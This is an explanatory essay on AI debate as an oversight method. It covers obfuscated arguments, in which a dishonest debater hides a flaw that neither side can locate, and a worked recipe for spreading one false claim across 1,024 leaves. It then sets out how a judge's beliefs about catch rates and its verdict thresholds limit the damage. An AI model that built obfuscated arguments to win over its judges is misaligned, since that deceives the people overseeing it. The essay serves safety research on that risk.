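# What AI debate still guarantees when some false arguments cannot be refuted

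## AI debate, its two guarantees, and the arguments that break them

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers the supervisor cannot find, or even check, alone. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge's verdict on who won serves as a training signal. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that the debater arguing for the truth would have the easier job. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they add that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

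In AI debate, two debaters, called Alice and Bob in the literature, see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, and a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains only what the other loses, but neither has to lie, because both may give the same answer. OpenAI's plain-language announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), uses the choice of a holiday as an example. Alice goes first and recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's reply would have ruled out Bali for a bad reason. The exchange ends when one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

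### One path down a large argument

A full case for an answer is often far too long for the judge to read. It has the shape of a tree, in which the main claim rests on several subclaims, each of those rests on further subclaims, and so on down to the leaves, which are small enough for the judge to decide directly. A debate follows a single path through this tree. Alice breaks the disputed claim into subclaims, Bob picks one he says is false, and Alice breaks that one up in turn, until they reach a leaf. The judge rules on the leaf, and whoever was right about it wins the debate.

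Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the task of counting the prime numbers up to some large limit. Alice states a total, then splits it into a count for the lower half of the range and a count for the upper half. Bob challenges one half, Alice splits that half, and they continue until they reach a single number. In a small example with the numbers from 1 to 16, the true count is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven.

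| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | What Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses. The debate took four challenges for sixteen numbers and would take twenty for a million. The judge would still only have to add pairs of counts and test one number at the end.

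### Completeness and soundness

Theorists want a debate protocol to be complete and sound, and the prime-counting game is both. Completeness means that a true claim wins if it is defended honestly. If Alice claims six primes and reports every smaller count correctly, Bob can only challenge true statements, so the path ends at a true leaf whichever way he steers. Soundness means that a false claim does not win. If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of her two smaller counts is wrong too, because they add up to the total. Bob can therefore always challenge a false count and steer the path to a false leaf.

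Each guarantee is useless without the other, because a judge could avoid accepting false claims by rejecting every claim, or avoid rejecting true claims by accepting every claim.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines the two guarantees as probabilities. A protocol has completeness *c* if the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least *c* whenever Alice plays honestly. It has soundness *s* if the judge accepts a false claim with probability at most *s* whenever Bob plays honestly, so a lower *s* is better. The definition requires *c* to be above one half and *s* below it; without randomness, *c* is 1 and *s* is 0. Any gap between them is enough, because repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens it. Both guarantees are worst-case, meaning that they must hold on every question and against every strategy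 the other side might use, including strategies that take unlimited computing time.

### The 2018 theorem and its unlimited debaters

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate can in principle deliver both guarantees for a very wide range of problems. Their proof replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, such a judge can settle the problems in the class P. Given a proposed solution to check, it can settle those in NP, a class that contains P and that most theorists believe is larger. With a debate of two statements, the judge can also determine whether Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply by Bob. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle the problems in PSPACE, the class of all problems that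 a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go and simulating a deterministic physical process for exponentially many steps.

The theorem states that for every problem in PSPACE one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in the debate gives the right answer. The proof is mostly translation. By a textbook result, one can write any question *q* from a PSPACE problem as a chain of alternating conditions:

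∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

In words, there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂, and so on, for which the judge H says yes. Alice chooses each value that follows "there is", and Bob chooses each value that follows "for every". If the formula is true, Alice can get H to say yes whatever Bob chooses, which is completeness. If it is false, Bob can get H to say no whatever Alice chooses, which is soundness.

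*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a computation of *m* elementary logical steps, the judge needs to read only log₂(*m*) + 3 bits of the transcript, or about 23 bits for a million steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge looks only at that step and its two inputs.

All of this assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, as Irving and colleagues state openly. They call the complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect real learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE. Bob relies on this assumption when he challenges the false half of a range, because he has to count the primes in it himself. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2 to the power *n*/2 steps for numbers of *n* binary digits. For 200-digit binary numbers, that is already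 about 10³⁰ steps, more than a real Bob could carry out.

In that example a real Alice could not work out the total either, so little is lost if the debate fails to settle it. The failure does more damage when both debaters can work out the answer to a question but neither can find the flaw in an argument about it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the point where existing protocols would fail, when the debaters are equally strong and both have limited computation. Training also produces equally strong debaters, since the natural way to train them is to have one model play against itself. Bob therefore has no extra computation to search for what Alice has hidden.

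### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on experiments in which people played both debaters and the judge, mostly on physics questions. Barnes and Christiano had changed the rules to fix a series of problems, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording. But none of their changes fixed the problem that a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

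They called this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false and that it contains a flaw, but neither can feasibly locate the flaw. Only a small number of steps are faulty, and the argument is so large that nobody is likely to find one of them by working through it in any simple way. The honest debater's best reply is therefore that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

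Such arguments are dangerous because honest ones can look the same. A true conclusion may also need a long argument in which a single error would be fatal, and the dishonest debater can then falsely claim that it contains an error no one can locate. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who vouches for it and another who doubts it but can't say where it goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano add that, for the problem to arise, the honest debater must also have no way to persuade the judge that any flaw would have been found by now.

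Their illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as part of a factoring challenge. It is the product of two large primes, and nobody is known to have found them. Yet anyone with a computer can establish that it is composite, because some tests detect compositeness without producing a factor. The idea behind them also works on small numbers. For any odd prime *p*, dividing 2 to the power *p* − 1 by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ (16,384) by 15 leaves 4, so 15 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 3 and 5. The Miller–Rabin test, a refinement of this idea, easily handles numbers the size of RSA-2048.

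Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. In the version of this example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), she divides the range from 1 to the number into intervals and claims that none contains a factor other than 1 and the number itself. At most two of these subclaims are false. Bob knows from a primality test that a factor exists, but not which interval contains it. If there are a thousand intervals, a random guess has at most a 1 in 500 chance of finding a false subclaim. Alice then divides the chosen interval, and Bob has to guess again. Almost every path ends at a true claim that a particular number does not divide RSA-2048. The judge confirms this by division and awards the debate to Alice.

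Playing better would not help Bob. Suppose Alice always divides the interval into ten and Bob can reliably choose a part that contains a factor. After about 617 rounds, his choices would give every digit of the factor. A reliable strategy for winning this debate would therefore be a method for factoring RSA-2048, and the security of the RSA cryptosystem depends on nobody having one.

Barnes and Christiano use just two intervals, below and above some number X, chosen so that a factor seems equally likely to be in either. In their version, the honest debater also argues that a certain test reports the number as composite, and gives a proof that the test is correct. The dishonest debater can then raise the honest debater's own objection in the same words, that some step in the proof must be wrong but it is hard to say which. If the judge checks steps at random, those in the honest proof always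 hold up, but those in the dishonest argument almost always do too.

They do not believe this example would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look very different. An honest debater might well convince the judge that checking the proof of a primality test is far easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that there is none, while failing to find a factor is not evidence that there are none. The judge could then learn to distrust arguments of the dishonest kind. They worry more because of the physics questions, where as far as they could tell nothing set the obfuscated arguments apart, and because of mathematical proofs that experts believed for years before someone found the error. In the discussion under the post, Barnes adds that an expert may well sense that something is off. But if the expert's reason is that the approach feels messy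 after many physics problems, it doesn't help, because a judge cannot check it.

The RSA example is therefore poor evidence about how often debate fails in practice. But it does show that the 2018 guarantee fails for debaters with limited computation, because the guarantee covers every question and one counterexample is enough to disprove it.

### What limited debaters can vouch for

The hope behind debate was that debaters could show that a huge argument can be trusted by exploring only a small part of it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory, shows how obfuscation can remove that saving. Suppose that an AI system reasons in a thousand steps, and that a person can check a step only once it has been broken into a thousand smaller ones. Writing everything out takes a million steps. A debate needs about two thousand, because Alice writes out the first thousand,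 Bob picks one, and Alice expands only that one. But if Bob cannot tell which of the thousand is wrong, he has to check them all, which again takes a million steps.

This led Barnes and Christiano to judge it "overly optimistic" to hope that debate could handle NEXP, a still larger class in which even the written proof of an answer may be exponentially long. They had themselves extended the 2018 result to that class. They now concluded that if the honest debater has limited computation, one can essentially trust only the conclusions that the debater has enough computation to verify.

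If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the class of problems that debate can decide shrinks from PSPACE to MA (Merlin-Arthur). In MA, a powerful but untrustworthy prover, Merlin, gives Arthur one proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time using random coin tosses. If the claim is true, there must be a proof that Arthur accepts with probability above two thirds. If the claim is false, his probability of accepting any proof must be below one third. For debate, this roughly means that one debater must be able to write out the whole argument and the other must be able to read all of it.

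Debate is still useful within that limit. In the basic protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023), Alice writes out the whole argument, Bob points to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step, so the amount of human judgement needed stays constant however long the argument grows. But the debaters must read the whole argument, so debate can no longer handle arguments too large for them to read.

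Barnes and Christiano argue that this loss matters in practice. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident about many things without being able to write down, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. That confidence often rests on concepts and intuitions built up over long experience, and a trained model's knowledge may be similar. Barnes and Christiano allow that debate may still work for large arguments that are robust. Such an argument goes wrong only when many of its steps are wrong, so a random search will probably find one of the bad steps.

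The judge has no good policy for long arguments that nobody has refuted. Accepting them gives up soundness, since an obfuscated argument will then win. Rejecting them because they may hide a flaw gives up completeness, since honest arguments look the same. The worst-case guarantee is therefore lost. Leaving the judge unsure is a much smaller problem than leaving the judge confidently wrong. As Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 about questions that human judges might be unable to follow: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." Neither the theorem nor its counterexample settles which outcome to expect, or how often.

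## What a judge can infer when no flaw is found

A debate that ends without exposing a flaw still gives the judge some evidence that the argument is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on the catch rate, the probability that the debate would have exposed a flaw if the argument had one. The catch rate is easy to calculate for one kind of obfuscated argument, which Barnes and Christiano construct in formal logic.

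### One false leaf among 1,024

Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks another claim, A, that both debaters consider 50% likely to be true, and argues for two subclaims (⇒ means "implies"):

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

Together, the two subclaims imply F. In logic, "X implies Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. Since F is false, subclaim 2 is false if A is true, and true if A is false. So exactly one subclaim is false, and neither debater knows which.

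Alice then picks two more claims, B and C, which again seem 50% likely, and splits each subclaim in two:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

A true subclaim always splits into two true ones, because an implication cannot be false when its conclusion is true. A false subclaim splits into one true and one false. Suppose A is false. If B is true, 1.1 is false, and 1.2 is true because its condition is false. If B is false, 1.1 is true, and 1.2 is false because its condition is true and its conclusion is false. When A is true, the truth of C determines in the same way which of 2.1 and 2.2 is false.

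| A | B | C | The one false leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | 2.1 |
| True | Either | False | 2.2 |
| False | True | Either | 1.1 |
| False | False | Either | 1.2 |

If the debaters' doubts about A, B and C are independent, each row has a probability of one quarter. The roundabout form of the subclaims keeps the number of false leaves at one. If Alice had defended A with plain "B" and "B ⇒ A", A could have been true while B was false, and Bob would have had an extra flaw to find.

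After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 leaves, and still only one is false. Bob could find the false leaf by settling one claim like A at each level, but if he has even odds of guessing each claim correctly, his chance of getting the whole path right is 1 in 1,024.

The recipe shows how to spread an error across many claims, but it does not by itself produce leaves a judge could decide, since each split makes the claims longer. Barnes and Christiano describe a looser version for debates in ordinary language. Alice looks for a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support her answer if the judge assumes it. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer, then does the same for the next claim down. After many repetitions,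 either she is defending something true, or she has collected so many false assumptions that a false answer is easy to defend.

### How much silence is worth

Now suppose that a judge can check single leaves, picks ten of the 1,024 at random and finds all ten true. A Bayesian judge starts with a prior, the probability that the claim is true before the debate, and revises it according to how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Call the prior *p* and the catch rate *c*. If the claim is true and Alice has argued for it honestly, there is no flaw, so the judge is certain to find none. If the claim is false, the judge finds none with probability 1 − *c*. The probability that the claim is true, given that no flaw turned up, is therefore:

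*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

Here *c* is 10/1,024, or about 0.0098, so the checks miss the false leaf with a probability of about 0.990. A prior of 0.5 rises only to about 0.5025. Both debaters know that F is false, but the judge does not learn this from the debate. The judge remains unsure but has not been misled.

In the prime-counting game, by contrast, an honest Bob always finds the flaw, so the catch rate is 1 and an unrefuted claim is certainly true whatever the prior. A judge checking Alice's 1,024 leaves at random would have to check 922 of them to reach a catch rate of 0.9. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can make that many checks doesn't need an elaborate debate, because the debaters could write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate human judgement could review them. Random checks work better on arguments with many flaws. If 100 of the 1,024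 leaves were false, ten checks would find at least one false leaf about 64% of the time, and ten checks that found none would raise a prior of 0.5 to about 0.74.

Outside AI, philosophers since Locke have treated this reasoning as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance, in which someone accepts a claim because nobody has disproved it. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, replied that many such arguments are legitimate and that the textbook examples are merely weak. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, use a staff picnic to illustrate what makes these arguments strong or weak. The organiser tells you that your colleague Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". This is no evidence either way if nobody has answered the invitation yet, but if everyone has answered, Smith is coming.

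### The catch rate the judge believes in

A judge cannot observe the catch rate and has to estimate it. Suppose the judge in the example wrongly believes it is 0.9. The same ten clean checks now move the judge from a prior of 0.5 to a posterior of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91.

| Catch rate the judge believes in | From a prior of 0.5 | From a prior of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0098 (the true rate) | 0.5025 | 0.2016 |
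| 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The size of the mistake is easiest to see in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Finding no flaw should multiply the odds by 1/(1 − *c*). A judge who believes in a catch rate *b* multiplies them by 1/(1 − *b*) instead, so the judge's odds are too high by a factor of

(1 − *c*) / (1 − *b*)

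In the example, the factor is 0.990/0.1, or 9.9, for every prior. If the judge's estimate is right, *b* equals *c* and the factor is 1, however low the catch rate is. A low catch rate therefore leaves the judge uninformed, but false confidence comes only from the gap between the believed and true rates.

If 1,000 claims are debated and half are false, the checks expose about five. The judge gives each of the other 995 a 0.91 probability of being true, although about 495 of them are false. With a prior of 0.2, 800 of the claims are false and the checks expose about eight. The judge gives each of the remaining 992 a probability of 0.71, although about 792 of them are false. The judge is less confident than in the first case but wrong more often, and has gone from thinking that each claim was probably false to thinking that it was probably true.

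A judge has good reason to start from a high estimate of the catch rate, because debate depends on one. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes says that a transcript in which one side seems to win is evidence for that side's answer only if the opponent is "actually bringing up all the relevant criticisms". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) says that in classic protocols, a debater who cannot identify a flaw in the opponent's argument loses. In effect, that rule assumes a catch rate of 1, the bottom row of the table, where the prior no longer matters.

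A judge may also forget that a debater chose the argument in order to win. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models such a judge, who treats the arguments as if they had arisen independently. This judge might take Alice's case for an ordinary bad argument with, say, 100 false leaves. The judge would then believe the catch rate was 0.64 and end with a credence of 0.74 instead of 0.5025.

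Psychologists have found similar effects in memory and perception. Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, argues that to conclude that something is absent, one must know that one would have noticed it. In his example, a shopper smells no durian, a fruit with an intense odour, and sniffs a mandarin to make sure that her nose is working. She learns nothing about the shop's stock from the mandarin, but smelling it makes her more certain that there are no durians. Mazor also describes experiments in which Strack and colleagues changed participants' beliefs about their own catch rate, leading some to believe that common words are easier to remember than rare ones and others to believe the opposite. These beliefs affected what participants inferred from having no memory of a word. In a later test, those who thought common words were easier to remember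 were more likely to judge that a common word had not been on the list.

When Bob reports no flaw, a judge has to estimate what somebody else would have noticed, which may be harder still. In a study of 80 people, *Differential Effects of Experience and Information Cues on Metacognitive Judgments*, 22.5% of those shown a subtle change noticed it, compared with 72.5% of those shown a salient one. Their estimates of whether other people would notice did not differ significantly between the two changes. The estimates depended instead on whether they had noticed the change themselves, averaging 5.71 among those who had and 2.95 among those who had not. The sample is small, and spotting a visual change differs greatly from spotting an error in physics, but a judge who relies on personal experience in the same way will misjudge Bob's catch rate whenever Bob's task is harder or easier than it looks.

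### Where the prior comes from

When the catch rate is close to zero, finding no flaw barely changes the judge's belief, so the debate fails to correct a bad prior, which is enough to produce a bad verdict. A judge who starts out 90% sure of a false claim will still be about 90% sure after ten clean checks, even if the judge's estimate of the catch rate is correct.

Alice can exploit this by choosing false claims that look plausible. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* describes misleading arguments that take a lot of counter-argument to disprove. A dishonest debater can use them to stall until the judge runs out of patience and relies on a superficial impression of the topic, which may be wrong.

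An experimenter can separate the two kinds of error by asking for the judge's prior before the debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge starts each debate by reading the question and stating initial probabilities for the answers. If a judge then moves far towards Alice's answer, even though nobody could have found the flaw in her argument, the debate has raised the judge's confidence without providing evidence to justify it.

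### "There is a flaw somewhere"

An honest Bob facing an obfuscated argument can truthfully say that it contains a flaw he cannot locate. A dishonest Bob facing a sound argument will say the same, because he has no better reply. In the model of *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), a Bayesian judge bases the verdict on a total log-likelihood ratio, which combines the evidence from the debaters' initial answers and their messages. A message supports an answer to the extent that it is more likely to appear when that answer is right. If both Bobs always say there is a flaw they cannot locate, that message has a likelihood ratio of 1. It therefore adds 0 to the total log-likelihood ratio and should not change the judge's belief.

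Being more precise does not help Bob. Barnes and Christiano changed their rules so that a debater can make one probability depend on another. In the formal example, Bob can say that A is 50% likely, and that "A ⇒ F" has no chance of being true if A is true. This expresses exactly what he knows, that one of the two subclaims must be false. But a dishonest Bob can give the same probabilities for a sound argument.

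A dishonest debater can easily copy what an honest one says, but Barnes and Christiano had a rule that debaters must give up a little of their score to choose which subclaim to pursue. As Barnes explains to Filan, an honest debater who knows where the mistake is will give up score several times, reach the mistake and win back everything they lost, whereas a dishonest critic of a sound argument keeps losing score and never finds a mistake. A debater's willingness to give up score is therefore good evidence of a flaw, as long as the honest debater can find it. In an obfuscated argument, the honest debater almost never finds the flaw, and so loses score just as a dishonest one would.

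What would carry weight is evidence about the catch rate itself. Often each debater gives an argument for a different answer, so that exactly one of the two arguments is flawed. Let *c*₁ be the catch rate for Alice's argument and *c*₂ the catch rate for Bob's. If neither side has exposed a flaw, the odds in favour of Alice's answer change by a factor of

(1 − *c*₂) / (1 − *c*₁)

If the two catch rates are equal, the judge learns nothing when no flaw is found, even if both rates are high. But if a flaw in Bob's argument would have been found with probability 0.9 and one in Alice's with probability 0.01, finding neither shifts the odds almost tenfold towards Bob. An honest debater could win the RSA-2048 debate this way, because a flaw in the honest proof would be much easier to find than one in the dishonest argument.

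### Arguing over whether a flaw would have been found

Sometimes the judge knows enough about a subject to estimate the catch rate unaided. Barnes says that in a debate about mechanics she might be suspicious of a complicated argument from forces, because arguments from energy are generally simpler. In quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. She cautions that her team's experiments had not firmly established that dishonest debaters can produce obfuscated arguments at will. The team wrote several, reviewed them and concluded that someone could become good at it with practice.

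The judge also cannot identify an obfuscated argument by how it is built. Such an argument does not follow the reasoning that led the debater to a belief, but an honest debater may also have to depart from their own reasoning if it relied on intuitions that the judge does not share.

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater should start a second debate, about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step. It works only if the reasons for suspicion can themselves survive a debate, and she doubted that they often would. Barnes and Christiano distinguish three situations in which an honest debater cannot convince the judge that the opponent would have found any flaw:

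- It isn't true, because the opponent could easily have missed one.
- It may be true, but the honest debater does not know.
- The honest debater knows it, but only from an intuition built on many examples, which a debate cannot convey.

In the interview, Barnes gives an example of an honest claim whose errors the opponent could easily miss. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In principle, the model could defend the rule by stating how well the rule worked on each half of the training data and inviting the opponent to challenge either figure. But a reasonably efficient model will not have kept those records, so neither debater can tell whether the figures are right.

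An honest Bob, by contrast, has to show that a flaw in Alice's argument would probably have stayed hidden. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes that he test her on a question whose answer he already knows. Suppose Alice claims to know that no interval contains a factor of some huge number. Bob secretly picks two primes, multiplies them and asks a fresh copy of Alice, which has not seen the debate, the same kind of question about the product. If the copy confidently gives a wrong answer, Bob can continue the debate on that question and win it, because this time he knows where the error is.

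The test requires problems in which Bob can plant a solution and which Alice cannot tell from real ones. The post shows that Bob cannot always plant a solution. Solving a proof-of-work puzzle, of the kind used in cryptocurrencies, means finding an input for which a scrambling function, called a hash, gives a prescribed output. Creating such a puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving one. If the output can vary, Bob can easily plant a solution by choosing the input first and calculating the output from it.

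A commenter pointed out that Alice has a simpler way out, since the fresh copy could answer "I don't know". The reply was that repeated answers of this kind would count against her only if the planted problems were provably about as hard as those in the debate, and that the researchers did not know how to formalise this. The discussion also mentions a test for milder cases, in which more work would eventually reveal the flaw. The test is to give each debater extra resources in turn and see whether the winner changes. It does not help with factoring, where no realistic amount of extra work is enough.

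### False doubts about a true argument

Suppose that Alice's claim is true, her long argument is sound, and Bob dishonestly insists that it hides a flaw. Barnes and Christiano drew up trees for honest arguments about their physics questions. Each tree covered less than half of its argument but already had more than 20 claims, and in some cases about 30. In the larger trees, the widest gap between the debaters' probabilities for a leaf was about 100% against 96%. If the judge checks a leaf with that gap and it holds, the odds that Alice is the honest debater rise by a factor of only 1/0.96, or about 1.04. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to side with the honest debater on it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

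Bob gains here by making the judge underestimate the catch rate, which is the probability that a real flaw would be found. If the catch rate is 0.9 and no flaw is found, the judge's probability that the claim is true should rise from 0.5 to 0.91. If Bob persuades the judge that the catch rate is only 0.01, that probability stays at about 0.50, and the judge remains unsure about a claim they should have believed.

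Understating the catch rate does less damage to a Bayesian judge's beliefs than exaggerating it. A dishonest Alice who exaggerates it can push the judge's belief in a false claim as close to certainty as she likes, while a dishonest Bob who understates it can at worst bring the judge back to the prior. That is still a serious error if the prior is low, because a true claim whose probability should have risen from 0.2 to 0.71 stays near 0.2.

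Bob could do more harm if the judge took the lack of a visible flaw as a sign that Alice had hidden one well. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* gives a historical example of this reasoning. In February 1942 Earl Warren, a California politician, told a congressional hearing that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". The absence of sabotage can be evidence of a plot only if it is more likely with a plot than without one. Finding no flaw can likewise count against a claim only if it happens more often when the claim is false than when it is true.

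Finding no flaw can also make an argument less likely to be sound. The formula above rules this out because it assumes that judges never fault a sound argument, but Hahn and colleagues use a fuller version that allows for false alarms. If judges wrongly fault 10% of sound arguments and catch only 1% of flawed ones, they find no fault in 90% of the sound arguments and 99% of the flawed ones. Finding no fault then lowers the probability that an argument is sound from a prior of 0.5 to about 0.48.

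## Verdict rules that leave a question undecided

When a judge cannot tell a sound argument from an obfuscated one, the rules can allow a third verdict, undecided, which accepts neither answer. This differs from ruling a claim false, which means accepting the opposite claim. The simplest such rule leaves a question undecided whenever the argument for an answer might be obfuscated.

This rule preserves soundness but weakens completeness. Obfuscated arguments no longer win, but neither do honest arguments that look the same, so some true claims never win. Since leaving every question undecided would be useless, the rule must specify how much doubt is needed to withhold a decision.

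### A threshold from costs

Designers of automatic classifiers have long faced the same choice between answering and declining. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for deciding when a pattern recognition system should decline to classify an input. The rule compares the expected loss from answering with the loss from declining. The paper also relates the system's error rate to how often it declines.

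Suppose that a false acceptance costs 100, an undecided verdict costs 1 and a correct acceptance costs nothing. If the judge believes that a claim is true with probability *p*, accepting it costs 100 × (1 − *p*) on average. The judge should therefore accept only if

100 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 1, or *p* ≥ 0.99

In general, if a false acceptance carries a loss of *a* and an undecided verdict carries a loss of *u*, the threshold is 1 − *u*/*a*. An undecided verdict arguably does no harm when the claim is false. If it carries a loss of 1 only when the claim is true, the threshold becomes 100/101, or about 0.9901, which is nearly the same.

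Chow's rule also covers the opposite verdict. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version for two classes, with a penalty of 1 for every error and *c* for declining to answer. The system answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 1 − *c*, answers "no" if it is below *c*, and declines in between. With *c* at 0.01, a judge would accept a claim if its probability is above 0.99, accept its opposite if the probability is below 0.01, and otherwise leave the question undecided.

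This much caution leaves many true claims undecided. If a judge is well-calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often claims are true, about 99 of every 100 claims it puts just below 0.99 are true. Leaving all 100 undecided prevents about one false acceptance but also keeps about 99 true claims from being accepted.

The threshold also gives a weaker guarantee than soundness. If the judge is well calibrated, at most 1% of the claims it accepts are false, but it may still accept more than 1% of the false claims. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are true, and the judge accepts all of these and 9 of the 100 false ones. Fewer than 1% of the accepted claims are false, but the judge has accepted 9% of the false ones.

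### Which overconfidence the threshold stops

In the earlier example, one of the argument's 1,024 leaves is false, and the judge has checked ten and found no fault. Three judges start from a prior of 0.5 but hold different beliefs about the catch rate.

| Catch rate the judge believes in | Judge's probability that the claim is true | Cost of accepting, as the judge estimates it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
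| 0.0098 (the true rate) | 0.5025 | 49.75 | Undecided |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 9.1 | Undecided |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.1 | Accept |

The evidence is the same in all three cases, so the true expected loss from accepting is 49.75 whatever the judge believes. The judge at 0.91 is badly overconfident but reaches the same verdict as the well-informed judge, so the overconfidence does no harm. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* explains that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls.

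Of 1,000 such claims, half of them false, about 995 survive the checks. The first two judges leave these undecided, for a total penalty of about 995. The third judge, at 0.999, accepts them all, including about 495 false ones, for a total penalty of about 49,500.

How much a judge must overestimate the catch rate to cross the threshold depends on their prior. A judge who starts at 0.5 accepts an unrefuted claim if they believe the catch rate is at least 0.99. The required rate is about 0.9975 from a prior of 0.2, but only about 0.91 from a prior of 0.9. A judge who starts at 0.99 accepts the claim before anyone has spoken, so a threshold does not stop Alice from exploiting a bad prior. No threshold helps if the judge assumes a catch rate of 1, which is in effect the assumption in classic protocols.

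*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) makes the general objection that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But small errors matter little. A judge who assigns a claim a probability of 0.992 when it should be 0.985 accepts it at an expected loss of 1.5, instead of the loss of 1 from leaving it undecided. The serious errors are large ones that put the judge's probability above the threshold, and a judge makes such an error by greatly overestimating the catch rate of an obfuscated argument.

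A rule based on the form of the argument would stop even the judge at 0.999 from reaching a verdict. For example, it might leave a question undecided whenever the argument has more than fifty steps that must all hold, however convincing the judge finds it. But sound arguments can have the same form, so the rule would also leave more true claims undecided.

### An exchange about completeness

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) presented a protocol in which obfuscation gives a debater no advantage on average, and which does not accept arguments that small errors in the subclaims could overturn. Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote that they needed arguments to be stable, or robust to such errors, "for usefulness, but not for safety". The discussion under the post focused on how much of an advance this was.

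Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, asked her why. He suggested that she might already have known that obfuscation threatened only completeness. If so, he thought most people familiar with the problem should still learn a good deal from the result. He also suggested that she might have found the proof of soundness too weak to matter in practice, because it shows only that a reasonably small strategy for Bob exists.

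Barnes replied that she had always thought of obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem. In their post, she and Christiano had asked how to distinguish certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones. They had not claimed that soundness was impossible, since a judge can achieve it by ignoring any argument that is plausibly obfuscated. She also doubted that the new protocol solved the examples in that post.

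Much of this disagreement is about what people believed beforehand. Anyone who thought that obfuscation would always let a dishonest debater win has good reason to change their mind. Barnes was in effect comparing the protocol with a judge who ignores suspicious arguments, and by that standard its value depends on how many more true claims it accepts. It does accept more, because a long argument can be stable, and a judge who ignored everything long and complicated would not accept it. The size of the gain depends on how many true claims have a stable argument, which Brown-Cohen and Irving say their work does not settle.

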